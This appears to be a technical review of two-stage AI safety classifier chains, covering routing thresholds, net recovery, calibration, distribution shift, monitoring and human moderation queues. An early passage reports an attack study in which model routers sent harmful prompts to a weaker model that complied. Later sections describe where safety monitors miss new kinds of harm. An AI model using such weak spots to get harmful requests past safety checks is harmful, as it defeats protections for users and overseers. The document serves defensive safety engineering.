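*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more favourable result on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless and harmful questions share alarming words. Probes trained on other parts of the set beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they relied on more than vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A test set whose harmless messages are all bland would not reveal this weakness, because even a keyword list does well on such a set.

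A router that is good at one task can also be worse than random at another. Kassem and colleagues gave 50 harmful prompts to the three open-source routers, which were trained on data about whose answers people prefer when comparing models. Two of the routers sent at least 92% of the prompts to the weaker model, and the third sent 52%. A coin toss would have sent about half. In the attacks they tried, the weaker model complied every time, while the stronger one refused the plainly worded requests.

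## Checking what the second stage adds in chains of safety classifiers

A second check helps only when it turns a wrong decision into a right one, so a router can pick out cases far better than chance and still gain little. The check changes nothing when both stages agree, whether they are right or wrong, and it adds an error when the second stage overrules a right decision. To find out whether a chain of classifiers sends too many cases to the second stage, an operator therefore has to compare both stages' decisions on the same labelled cases.

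### Corrections and breakages

The 250 GSM8K maths problems used by Pishehvar and colleagues illustrate the four possible outcomes. Their accuracy figures imply these counts:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |

They call sending a problem to the large model an escalation. An escalation is wasted if the small model was right, and harmful if the small model was right and the large one is wrong. Escalating all 250 problems would mean 93 wasted escalations, 22 of them harmful. Escalating the 107 problems that both models get wrong doesn't count as wasted, but it doesn't help either.

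Net recovery is the number of wrong answers the second stage corrects minus the number of right answers it breaks. Sending on all 250 problems gives 50 corrections and 22 breakages, a net recovery of 28. Sending only the 140 problems selected by semantic entropy gave a net recovery of 39, compared with about 16 for 140 random problems. Sending on the other 110 as well would therefore break 11 more answers than it corrected.

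The same thing happens in any chain that is more accurate than its second stage alone. If such a chain sends on every case and accepts the second stage's verdicts, it is only as accurate as the second stage, so sending on more cases must eventually make it less accurate.

Sending on the hardest cases is a poor way to find corrections. The small model solves the easy problems by itself and both models fail on the hardest, so the corrections lie mostly in between. On GSM8K, ranking problems by the number of steps in the official solution was about as good as guessing for finding the ones that only the large model solves (AUROC 0.522). A safety router could have the same trouble with messages too ambiguous for either classifier to judge.

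*Pyramid MoA* (2026), which is about routing between language models in general, turns this into a rule. Let e₁ be the chance that the first stage is wrong about a case, e₂ the chance that the second stage is wrong about it, c the cost of the check and v the value of a right decision. Sending the case on is worthwhile when

e₁ > c/v + e₂.

If a check costs 1% of what a right decision is worth and the second stage is wrong 5% of the time, sending a case on is worthwhile only when the first stage is more than 6% likely to be wrong. Even if checks were free, this threshold would be 5%, so an operator could still send too many cases to a fallible second stage.

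The operator of a safety chain also has to weigh the different kinds of breakage. The second stage may block a harmless message or let through a harmful one that the first stage would have blocked. Suppose it restores 60 harmless messages that the first stage would have blocked, but also lets through 10 threats. Its net recovery is 50. But if missing a threat is as bad as wrongly blocking 100 messages, the operator is worse off by the equivalent of 940 wrongly blocked messages.

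### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a two-threshold chain to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe uses activations from a middle layer of Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini already computes these when it processes a request, so the probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a language model would use to reread the text. Requests that score between the two thresholds go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is instructed to classify them.

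The team scored each classifier by a weighted average of its error rates on several test sets. The weights were 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary requests unrelated to security, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a harmless cybersecurity question. Attacks are very rare in real traffic, so the team wanted a classifier that almost never flags ordinary requests. On this measure, the probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Flash alone had 2.04%.

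Sending about 8% of requests to Flash brought the error below that of either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending a random 8% would have given an error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%. The chain therefore reduced the probe's error by more than 0.6 percentage points, while random routing would have reduced it by 0.05.

The chain can beat Flash because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Flash missed 14% of the attacks that unfold over several messages, while the probe missed 26%. But Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions, while the probe flagged only 7%. Sending every request to Flash would correct many of the probe's misses but would also wrongly flag many harmless questions that the probe had cleared.

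The method for choosing the thresholds starts by sending every request to Flash. It then returns requests to the probe from either end of the score range, always choosing the end where each avoided Flash call adds the least error. Some of these steps reduce the error, because they return requests that the probe gets right and Flash gets wrong. As the chain sends more requests to Flash, the error falls to a minimum and then rises, reaching 2.04% when Flash classifies everything.

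The location of the minimum is uncertain because the error bars are wide and most of them overlap. For the probe, the bars show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, and for Flash they reflect the size of the test sets. The team also plotted results for different thresholds directly on the test data, which may make the best point look slightly better than it is. The team doesn't consider this a problem because it varied only one parameter.

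The paper is also inconsistent about the best share of requests to send to Flash, giving about 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. It also reports that a chain of the probe and Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. If all requests cost the same to classify, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, and one-fiftieth would correspond to sending 2%. The 8% and the one-fiftieth may therefore describe different settings.

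The weights matter even more than the error bars. An earlier version of the measure gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the probe's threshold adjusted to match, its error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%, so the probe alone did better than the model meant to check it. With those weights, sending a random selection of requests to Flash would have raised the error. An operator should calculate net recovery with weights that reflect its own priorities, because someone else's weights may favour a different classifier.

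A more expensive second stage isn't necessarily better. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a larger model than Flash, but chains that used Flash did better than chains that used Pro at every cost level. Pro alone had an error of 2.21% under the final weights.

The best share of cases to send for a second check can also be zero. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests chains of AI judges that look for false or unsupported content. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first judge sent 20% to 30% of items to the next, and eventually fell as that share grew. For a fourth type, sending items on lowered accuracy at every share tested. Using a single threshold for every kind of harm could likewise send too many cases of one kind for a second check and too few of another.

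### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested cheap ways to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. A cheap first stage discards prompts with low scores as harmless, and an expensive classifier, as large as the chatbot's own model, judges the rest. The cost per harmless prompt is

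first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost,

where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage sends on. The team leaves harmful prompts out of the calculation because they make up a negligible share of real traffic.

The two best first stages were a probe and a version of the chatbot's model with only its last layer retrained. Either could cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was the better classifier, but the probe did best when the whole chain had to cost less than 5% as much as the large classifier. The team's illustrative prices help explain this. The probe costs 0.1% as much as the large classifier, so a 5% budget leaves enough to send 4.9% of harmless prompts on to the large classifier. The retrained layer costs 4.25%, which leaves enough for only 0.75%.

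Some of these chains did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different errors, so the first stage clears more harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged than harmful prompts it would have caught. But if the first stage's threshold is too high, the chain can do worse than the first stage alone, because it treats every prompt it doesn't send on as harmless. These results come from a fixed set of prompts, and the team had not yet tested the chains against people trying to get past them.

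Anthropic then developed this approach into *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first two-stage version described by Cunningham and colleagues sends about 10% of exchanges to a second classifier that costs about three times as much to run as the first. If a second-stage check costs 1 unit, first-stage screening costs 0.33 per exchange and second checks add an average of 0.10, for a total of 0.43. Screening accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. Halving the number of exchanges sent on would have saved only about 12%, so there was more money to save in the first stage.

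The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. When the probe sends an exchange on, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 55%, with the second classifier's, weighted 45%. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

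Dividing 5.5 by 0.05 gives 110, so about one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal. The other 109 had the same result as no check. This need not be over-routing, because an unnecessary check costs little here and the user still gets the same model's full answer. If every refusal stopped a dangerous answer, stopping one would take about 110 checks. If only one refusal in ten did, it would take about 1,100, which would cost $1.10 at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per check. Helping someone build a weapon could do far more than $1.10 of damage.

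The published rates don't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because one in 110 is an average over all escalations. They also don't show how many of the refused requests were dangerous. The paper describes the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, while Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. If nearly all the refused requests were harmless, stopping each dangerous answer would take far more than 110 checks. Labelling a sample of exchanges from just above and just below the threshold would help settle both questions.

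The second stage's contribution also depends on what the first stage would do alone. If the probe refused everything it now sends on, the system would refuse 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage restores answers for almost all of that traffic. But nobody would run the probe alone at such a low threshold, so a fairer comparison sets every classifier to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at a refusal rate of 0.1% on about 7,000 test exchanges, the probe and a small external classifier together missed fewer harmful exchanges than either did alone. The small classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's scores than with those of another external classifier, which suggests that the probe adds information of its own. The team chose the weighting of the two scores that did best on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

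The paper's cost figures are easy to misread. It lists the final system's relative compute overhead as 3.5%, but this is a percentage of what the previous generation of classifiers cost, not of what the chatbot costs. According to Anthropic's summary, the first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. Applying that figure to the previous generation gives the third column of this table:

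| System | Overhead, previous generation = 100 | Implied extra computing for the chatbot | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading every exchange | 150 | 36% | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Final version with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The 0.8% is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic said the new system would add if it ran on traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.0. The comparison is only approximate because the systems guarded different chatbots.

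The refusal rates have a similar problem. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% it published for the original classifiers, but the drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third. The first two-stage version refused even less than the final one. The final version's main advantage over that earlier version is that it uses about an eighth as much compute.

### How poor calibration widens the band

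A chain that escalates cases when the first stage is unsure depends on how well that stage's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the first stage escalates every case where its confidence is below 90%. If it is 85% confident about a third of all traffic but right about 98% of those cases, it will escalate the whole third, even though 49 out of 50 of those cases did not need a second check. A calibrated classifier would be 98% confident about these cases and would keep them. An overconfident classifier keeps cases that it should escalate. *Gatekeeper* (2025) uses the term "excessive deferral" for escalating requests that the small model could have handled, and tunes the small model's confidence to reduce it.

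In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how much wider the band can get. They trained two versions of a small safety classifier, with and without a step that adjusts its confidence according to how consistently it recognises the same case in different formats, such as a single prompt or a long conversation. For each version, they set a confidence threshold that let it decide at least 80% of the development cases alone, then tested both versions on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules.

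The version without the calibration step decided only 34% to 42% of these cases, so it would have sent on 58% to 66% instead of the intended 20% or less. The calibrated version would have sent on 22% to 27%. On one benchmark, calibration would have cut the share from 66% to 27%, saving about $195 per 1,000 cases at 50 cents a check.

However, the uncalibrated version was more accurate on the cases it kept, probably because it kept only the easiest ones. Its F1 on those cases was 0.88 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.75 for the calibrated version. The experiment had no second stage, so it can't show which version would make the better chain. That depends on how many of the additional cases a second classifier would correct. Comparing the two versions when they keep the same share of cases would also show whether calibration improved the ordering or only moved the threshold.

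*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 18 safety classifiers from four model families on 10 benchmarks. Before any adjustment, the classifiers' expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 6% to 28%. Rescaling the scores after training brought it below 2.5% in most cases. With calibrated scores, a chain of a 2-billion-parameter classifier and an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger classifier's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

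We can estimate from that saving what share of cases went to the large classifier. If compute is proportional to size, running the small classifier on everything takes 25% as much compute as running the large one. The chain takes 45%, and the remaining 20% is enough to send a fifth of the cases to the large classifier. Sending a random fifth would close a fifth of the accuracy gap between the two classifiers. If that gap were 5 points, random routing would leave 4, so coming within one point would be impressive. But random routing would also come within a point if the gap were only 1.2 points. We therefore can't tell from the saving how much the calibrated routing contributed unless we also know how accurate the small classifier is alone.

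### Training a router to find corrections

Even perfectly calibrated confidence can't show whether the second stage would do better. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a router, SafeRoute, to recognise the cases the second stage would correct. SafeRoute is a small neural network that uses the small classifier's internal representation of the text.

One of the test sets, WildGuardMix, contains 1,689 pairs of prompts and responses. The ideal router would send on 5.09% of them, which is 86 pairs, so at most 86 corrections are possible. The large classifier also gets some pairs wrong that the small one gets right. The published F1 scores and the number of harmful pairs imply between 38 and 103 of these breakages. Sending on every pair would therefore have a net recovery of at most 48, and it could be slightly below zero even though F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.71. (F1 can rise while the number of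 errors stays the same, because it gives no credit for harmless cases that a classifier correctly lets through.)

Lee and colleagues again used F1 to measure how well each method found the cases worth sending on. On WildGuardMix, SafeRoute scored 0.54, and a rule that sent on high-entropy cases, those the small classifier was unsure about, scored 0.29. Both did much better than sending on a random half of cases, which would score about 0.09, or sending on everything, which would score about 0.10.

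Calibration made the entropy rule worse. Across the six test sets, its average score fell from 0.35 to between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the calibration method. On WildGuardMix, temperature scaling reduced the score to 0.10, about the same as sending every case to the second stage. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number, so it can't change which cases are more uncertain than others. The drop must come from the threshold, which the team did not adjust.

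With that threshold, the small classifier sends on any case it rates between about 11% and 89% likely to be harmful. If the classifier was overconfident, temperature scaling would move many of its scores away from 0% and 100% and into this range, so many more cases would be sent on. Operators should therefore choose the thresholds again after recalibrating a classifier.

SafeRoute also did better than the entropy rule with a different large classifier, averaging 0.53 compared with 0.36. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, however, the entropy rule did better with both large classifiers. SafeRoute was trained on a single dataset, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may choose badly if that data doesn't represent the cases it meets.

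The router also has no direct information about what the large classifier has learned. Adding the large classifier's internal representation to the router's input improved the router's accuracy, but made the chain slower than using the large classifier for everything.

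## Checking that the advantage survives new kinds of requests

A test on labelled cases shows how a router performs on past traffic. After launch, users bring up new topics and change how they write, harm becomes more or less common, and engineers update the models around the router. Live cases then no longer resemble the test cases, which statisticians call distribution shift. The router's threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

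### How a fixed threshold goes wrong

When the smaller service routes its top two bands, it sends 5,000 of its 100,000 daily messages for a second check, with a capture share of 85% and a lift of 17.

Suppose a group of crime writers joins and sends 10,000 harmless messages a day in place of 10,000 ordinary ones. Because these messages mention guns and poison, 55% of them score above the threshold. The router now sends about 10,000 messages a day for a second check. It still captures 170 of the 200 harmful messages, so the capture share stays at 85%, but lift halves to 8.5. At $0.50 a check, the daily bill rises from $2,500 to $5,000.

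The capture share stays the same because it depends only on how harmful messages score. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the general result that when only the mix of cases a classifier isn't meant to catch changes, its recall stays the same, but its specificity (the share of those cases it correctly leaves alone) can change. In the example, specificity falls from 95% to 90% even though the classifier is the same.

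Something similar happened in hospitals in 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the threshold fixed, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the study didn't measure accuracy. So a jump in the share of cases routed to a second check is a reason to look at the new cases, but it doesn't prove over-routing.

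A change in the harm rate has a different effect. If the smaller service's harmful messages fall from 200 to 50 a day but score as before, the router still captures 85% of them, and its lift is still about 17. Its precision is another matter. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula for this case, which in the notation used here is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

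When π drops from 0.2% to 0.05%, precision falls from 3.4% to 0.9%. About 0.3% of messages in the second band are now harmful, which is below the break-even rate of 0.56% for a harmful message that does $100 of damage. The operator should stop routing that band, even though its marginal lift is still above 6.

New kinds of harm can do the opposite of what the crime writers did. Suppose 200 scam messages a day appear and score like ordinary messages, so the router sends only 5% of them for a second check. It now captures 180 of 400 harmful messages, or 45%, while the share of all messages it routes stays at 5%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that classifiers that block messages have the same problem, because harm they miss doesn't change the number of blocks and so doesn't show up in the block rate.

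Updating a language model can also break a router that nobody has changed. Some safety classifiers take as input an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) imitated an update by adding small random changes to the embeddings. Turning them by about one degree cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. A real update may do more or less damage than random noise, but an operator can't rely on the classifier's confidence to find out.

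Updating the chatbot can also make routing less useful. Suppose the new version refuses 60% of the harmful requests that the router captures. The capture share and lift stay the same, but the second stage recovers only about 40% as much harm as before, because the chatbot would have refused the other requests anyway.

Some routing methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover these changes. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) choose a threshold that limits, with a stated confidence, how often a cheaper model does unacceptably worse on the cases it receives. The proof assumes that the cases used to set the threshold and the live cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling the two sets together wouldn't change any of the statistics. That assumption would fail once the crime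 writers arrived.

### Leaving out whole categories of harm

Future messages can't be labeled in advance, so a test can imitate an unfamiliar topic by leaving a whole category out of the training data. Bhatti and Vaddina did this in *False Floors* with results from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. The data covers 44 language models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Two AI judges had graded every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge marked it harmful.

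Their router chooses which model answers a request. The main experiment went as follows:

1. They drew pools of two, three or five models at random, and also used all 44 as one pool.
2. They divided the requests into five parts, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each part. In a random split, the same categories appear in training and testing. In a held-out split, each category stays in one part, so every test request belongs to a category that is new to the router.
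3. The router learned to predict, from a request's wording, how likely each model was to answer harmfully, and it chose the model with the lowest prediction. A setting tuned on the training data determined how much weight the individual request got relative to each model's average. With no weight on the request, the router sends everything to one model.
4. They compared the router with the best fixed model, a single model that answers every request.

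The result depends on how the experimenter picks that fixed model. An honest baseline is the model with the least harm in the training data, which an operator could really have chosen. A hindsight baseline is the model with the least harm in the test data, which nobody could have known in advance. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, had already proved that hindsight tips the comparison in the fixed model's favour, and they recommend choosing the baseline on separate data. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this matters for harm. With held-out categories, these were the average shares of requests that got a harmful answer:

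| Models in pool | Router | Honest baseline | Hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3% | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

The router beats the honest baseline by 0.7 percentage points with two models and by 3.1 with 44, but loses to the hindsight baseline at every pool size. With 44 models, no router could beat the hindsight baseline, because in each of the five parts at least one model gave no harmful answers. The safest model overall answered 3.3% of the 393 requests harmfully, so the hindsight baseline has to switch models between parts.

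A companion run compared the two kinds of split. Choosing the model with hindsight improved results by only 0.3 to 3.0 points of harm under random splits, but by 4.5 to 11.3 points when categories were held out. The difference is larger with held-out categories because a model that is safe on familiar categories may not be safe on new ones. For pools of two, choosing from the training data gave the wrong model 21% of the time when categories were held out, and each wrong choice worsened the result by 20 points of harm on average. Under random splits, the choice was wrong 6% of the time and worsened the result by 4 points.

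The router also did much better on familiar categories. Under random splits, it beat even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Its AUROC was much higher because a router that has seen a category can learn which models handle it badly, which helps as long as the traffic stays the same.

### Where the router's gain comes from

Bhatti and Vaddina use a simple identity to locate the gain. A request is deferred if the router gives it to a model other than the baseline's. On all other requests, the router and the baseline use the same model, so their harm is identical. The whole difference therefore comes from the deferred requests:

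router's harm − baseline's harm = share deferred × (−average benefit per deferral).

Suppose a baseline model answers 100 of 1,000 requests harmfully, and a router defers 200 of the 1,000 to other models. The baseline would have answered 40 of those 200 harmfully, and the other models answer 30 harmfully. The average benefit is 10/200, or 5 points, on the 20% of requests deferred, so overall harm falls by 1 point, from 10% to 9%. If the topics change and the other models answer 50 of the 200 harmfully, while the baseline would still have answered 40 harmfully, the average benefit becomes −5 points and the router does 1 point more harm than the baseline. The share deferred is 20% in both cases, so the operator has to check the deferred cases to detect the change.

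In the experiment with all 44 models, the router deferred nothing in three of the five parts. In the other two it deferred every request, with an average benefit of 7.7 points. Averaging over the five parts gives two-fifths of 7.7, or the 3.1 points in the table. (The identity holds for each part separately, and multiplying averages taken across parts can give a wrong answer.)

Even this gain came from using a better fixed model, not from treating requests differently. In each part of the data, the tuned router sent every request to one model, and in two parts that model was better than the baseline's. In the smaller pools, the router sent every test request to the honest baseline's model in 82% to 91% of cells, where a cell is one pool tested on one part of the data, so the median gain was zero. With two models, choosing a better fixed model accounted for 98% of the average gain.

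The size of these effects is uncertain. When Bhatti and Vaddina counted only the verdicts of one judge, a GPT model, the router's gain with 44 models disappeared, and the gain from hindsight fell from 11.3 points to 1.2. They also compared the two kinds of split on seven safety datasets, including this one, and on three of them the difference passed the statistical test they had chosen in advance. On the largest dataset, with 87 models and 5,694 prompts, the gain from hindsight with two models was 0.5 points for held-out categories and 0.02 for random splits.

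None of these figures can be applied to a router between stages, because that router makes a different decision, namely which cases get another check. The router behind them also learned from only about 314 requests at a time, which may be why it was so little help with new categories. Choosing a keyword list or a threshold because it did best on the test data can make it look better than it is. Random routing doesn't have this problem because it involves no such choice.

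The identity still holds if the baseline is to check nothing. The smaller service routes 5% of messages to its second stage. Of those, 3.4% are harmful, and the second stage catches 90% of the harmful ones, so it recovers 0.05 × 0.034 × 0.9, or 153 harmful messages per 100,000. After the crime writers arrive, the share routed doubles and the benefit per check halves.

An operator can also run the held-out test here by training the first stage without one category of cases, such as self-harm, then checking whether it still beats random routing on that category when both route the same share of cases. If the classifier comes from a supplier and the operator can't retrain it, the closest substitute is to test it on messages about topics that emerged after its training.

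### A monitoring routine

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error message, because correct labels rarely arrive in real time. The operator therefore has to collect labels. The routine below uses the smaller service's numbers, and its limits are starting points to adjust.

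The **routed share** takes no extra work to record, so the operator can plot it daily. With that plot, they would have spotted the crime writers on their first day, but never the scam.

To track the harm rate in the second band, the lowest one routed, reviewers label 1,000 random messages from just above the threshold each week. The band normally has a harm rate of 1.25%, so they should find about 12 or 13 harmful messages. An alarm set to go off at five or fewer would do so by chance in about 1.5% of weeks. If the harm rate fell to 0.3%, which is too low to justify the checks, the alarm would go off in about 90% of weeks.

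Reviewers also label a random sample of 1,000 messages a day from those the router let through. At $0.50 each, this adds $500 to a daily bill of $2,500. The 95,000 messages let through each day normally include 30 harmful ones, so a week's sample should contain about two. With the scam, it would contain about 16. An alarm set at seven or more would almost certainly go off in the scam's first full week, and would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and band sampling can provide more information from the same number of labels.

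Dobi and colleagues keep Pinterest's daily sample independent of the thresholds used for enforcement, so that moving a threshold doesn't change the measurement. The system alerts a staff member when the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect. If daily errors are independent, that smallest change is about three-quarters of the margin of error on one day's estimate. After an alert, the team first relabels the same items and has experts check the ones that moved the estimate most, in case labelling mistakes caused the change.

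Weekly figures are better for this check than long running averages. In an example from *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recall drops from 75% to 50%, but the running average is still 62.5% because it gives extra weight to the earlier period, when the relevant cases were more common.

Alarms that need no labels are cheaper but much less sensitive to rare harm. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of recent scores with a reference sample. It detected 87% of the changes in a test, after about 40 messages on average, but the test switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far larger change than most services will see. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until he recalibrated the monitor. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor uses a classifier's internal activity to estimate how often its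 verdicts are wrong. It detected all ten unfamiliar categories of harm that they slowly added to a stream of traffic, one at a time. In the median run, however, the alarm sounded only after about 420 items from the new category had arrived and the category made up 11.5% of traffic, whereas the scam makes up 0.2%.

**Alarms by topic.** Harm aimed at one group, or written in a new code, can grow while overall traffic barely changes, so *DriftGuard* (2026) monitors these areas separately. If the routed share of a topic with 2,000 messages a day rises from 5% to 20%, the service's overall routed share rises only from 5% to 5.3%.

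An operator who looks only at totals can also choose the wrong remedy. If the crime writers' routed messages all land in the second band, the band's harm rate falls to 0.55%, just below break-even, and the operator might stop routing the whole band and miss 50 harmful messages a day. Without the writers' messages, the band's harm rate is 1.4%, well above break-even, so the rest of the band is still worth routing. If reviewers read 600 of the writers' routed messages and find no harm, the rule of three puts their harm rate below 0.5%, and the operator can raise the threshold for fiction alone.

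The limit for each topic has to be stricter than the limit for the total, because false alarms add up across topics. With 50 topics and a 1% weekly chance of a false alarm in each, about 40% of weeks would have at least one.

A list of topics also can't include topics nobody has thought of. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), about a safety filter that the company Sangfor runs for its customers, reports that Sangfor learns of missing categories mainly through those customers. One bank, for instance, found that the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's staff group such cases and decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

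Complaints can also prove that a router misses too much. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) calculates that a platform that aims to catch 95% of harm has failed if confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals, because the target allows only 5 misses for every 95 catches. The smaller service aims for 85%, so its limit is 30 confirmed misses for every 170 catches. Staying under the limit proves little, because many people never complain. The ratio can also rise because removals have fallen, for example after a rule change, so the operator needs to watch the number of removals as well.

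The operator has reason to repeat the comparison with random routing, topic by topic and on fresh cases, when a second look at the labels confirms any of these alarms. The same is true after an update to the first stage, the second stage or the chatbot, or a launch in a new country or language, even if there has been no alarm. The operator should set the threshold and the simple rules used for comparison before anyone labels the new cases.

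If the router fails, its replacement needs the same test. Sandoval and Topcu accept a repair only if, on new traffic not used in the repair, the system catches about as much harm as it did before the change and blocks few additional harmless items. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, refitting a small add-on to the classifier passed this test within a limited labelling budget. The other 21 would have needed more labels or a retrained classifier.

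## Judging queues for human content moderators

An operator can pay for more computing to run a larger classifier on more cases, but a team of moderators has a fixed number of hours. Once those hours are full, every low-risk post the router adds delays other posts or pushes one out of the queue.

The router is often only one of several sources of reviewers' work. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how Reddit posts reach the moderators' queue when users report them or a rule-based tool called AutoModerator flags them. On Facebook, a user's report or a classifier's flag creates a review job, and two users who report the same post can create two jobs. An operator who sets the router's threshold to fill the reviewers' whole day therefore leaves no time for a surge in reports.

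### How low-risk posts delay serious ones

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues before making them. In one example, managers consider giving a second queue to a team in Texas. The reviewers' time stays at 1,660 hours, while the work they handle rises 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

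The wait grows so much because the reviewers' spare time falls from 59 hours to 7. In the simplest model of a queue, where posts arrive at random and join a single line, the average time in the queue, in days, is

1 / (checks possible per day − posts routed per day).

Halving a team's spare capacity doubles the wait. The Texas team loses about seven-eighths of its spare capacity, so the formula predicts a wait roughly eight times as long, which is close to the simulator's result.

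Suppose the smaller service's reviewers can make 5,100 checks a day and take messages in order of arrival. The service's top two bands contain 5,000 messages, 170 of them harmful.

| Messages routed per day | Routed share | Average time in queue |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 4.6% | 3 minutes |
| 5,000 | 5% | 14 minutes |
| 5,090 | 5.09% | 2.4 hours |
| 5,500 | 5.5% | 13 hours after a week, and still rising |

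At 5,500 messages a day, the backlog grows by 400 a day. The 500 messages from the top of the third band might include two harmful ones, but adding them to the queue makes the other 170 harmful messages wait more than half a day by the end of the first week. A threat that gets 100 views an hour would have about 24 views after 14 minutes, but more than 1,300 after 13 hours.

Sorting the queue by urgency speeds up review of the serious posts that the classifier detects, but a company that has promised to review everything within a set time can't leave low-risk posts waiting forever. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a compromise in which a post's priority is its predicted chance of needing escalation plus a bonus that grows as the post waits. A larger bonus meant fewer missed deadlines but longer waits for urgent posts.

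Serious posts sometimes wait a long time for review. Singh and colleagues found median delays of hours to days on Bluesky for several labels that probably involve human review, including the one for threats. Those delays may come from too few reviewers, too many flags or both.

A company can also shorten a queue by taking out the posts least likely to break a rule. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company does this with large language models, taking out a post when the models predict with high confidence that it breaks no rule, so that reviewers can spend their time on likelier violations. Meta would have to review a random sample of the posts taken out to learn whether any were harmful.

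### Why reviewers may miss more when harm is rare

Sending reviewers more low-risk posts may also make them worse at spotting the harmful ones. People who search images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first visual search experiment on this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

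Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of trials and one with targets in 40% to 60%. They looked separately at sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from everything else) and the criterion (how much evidence people need before they report a target). When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity did not change significantly.

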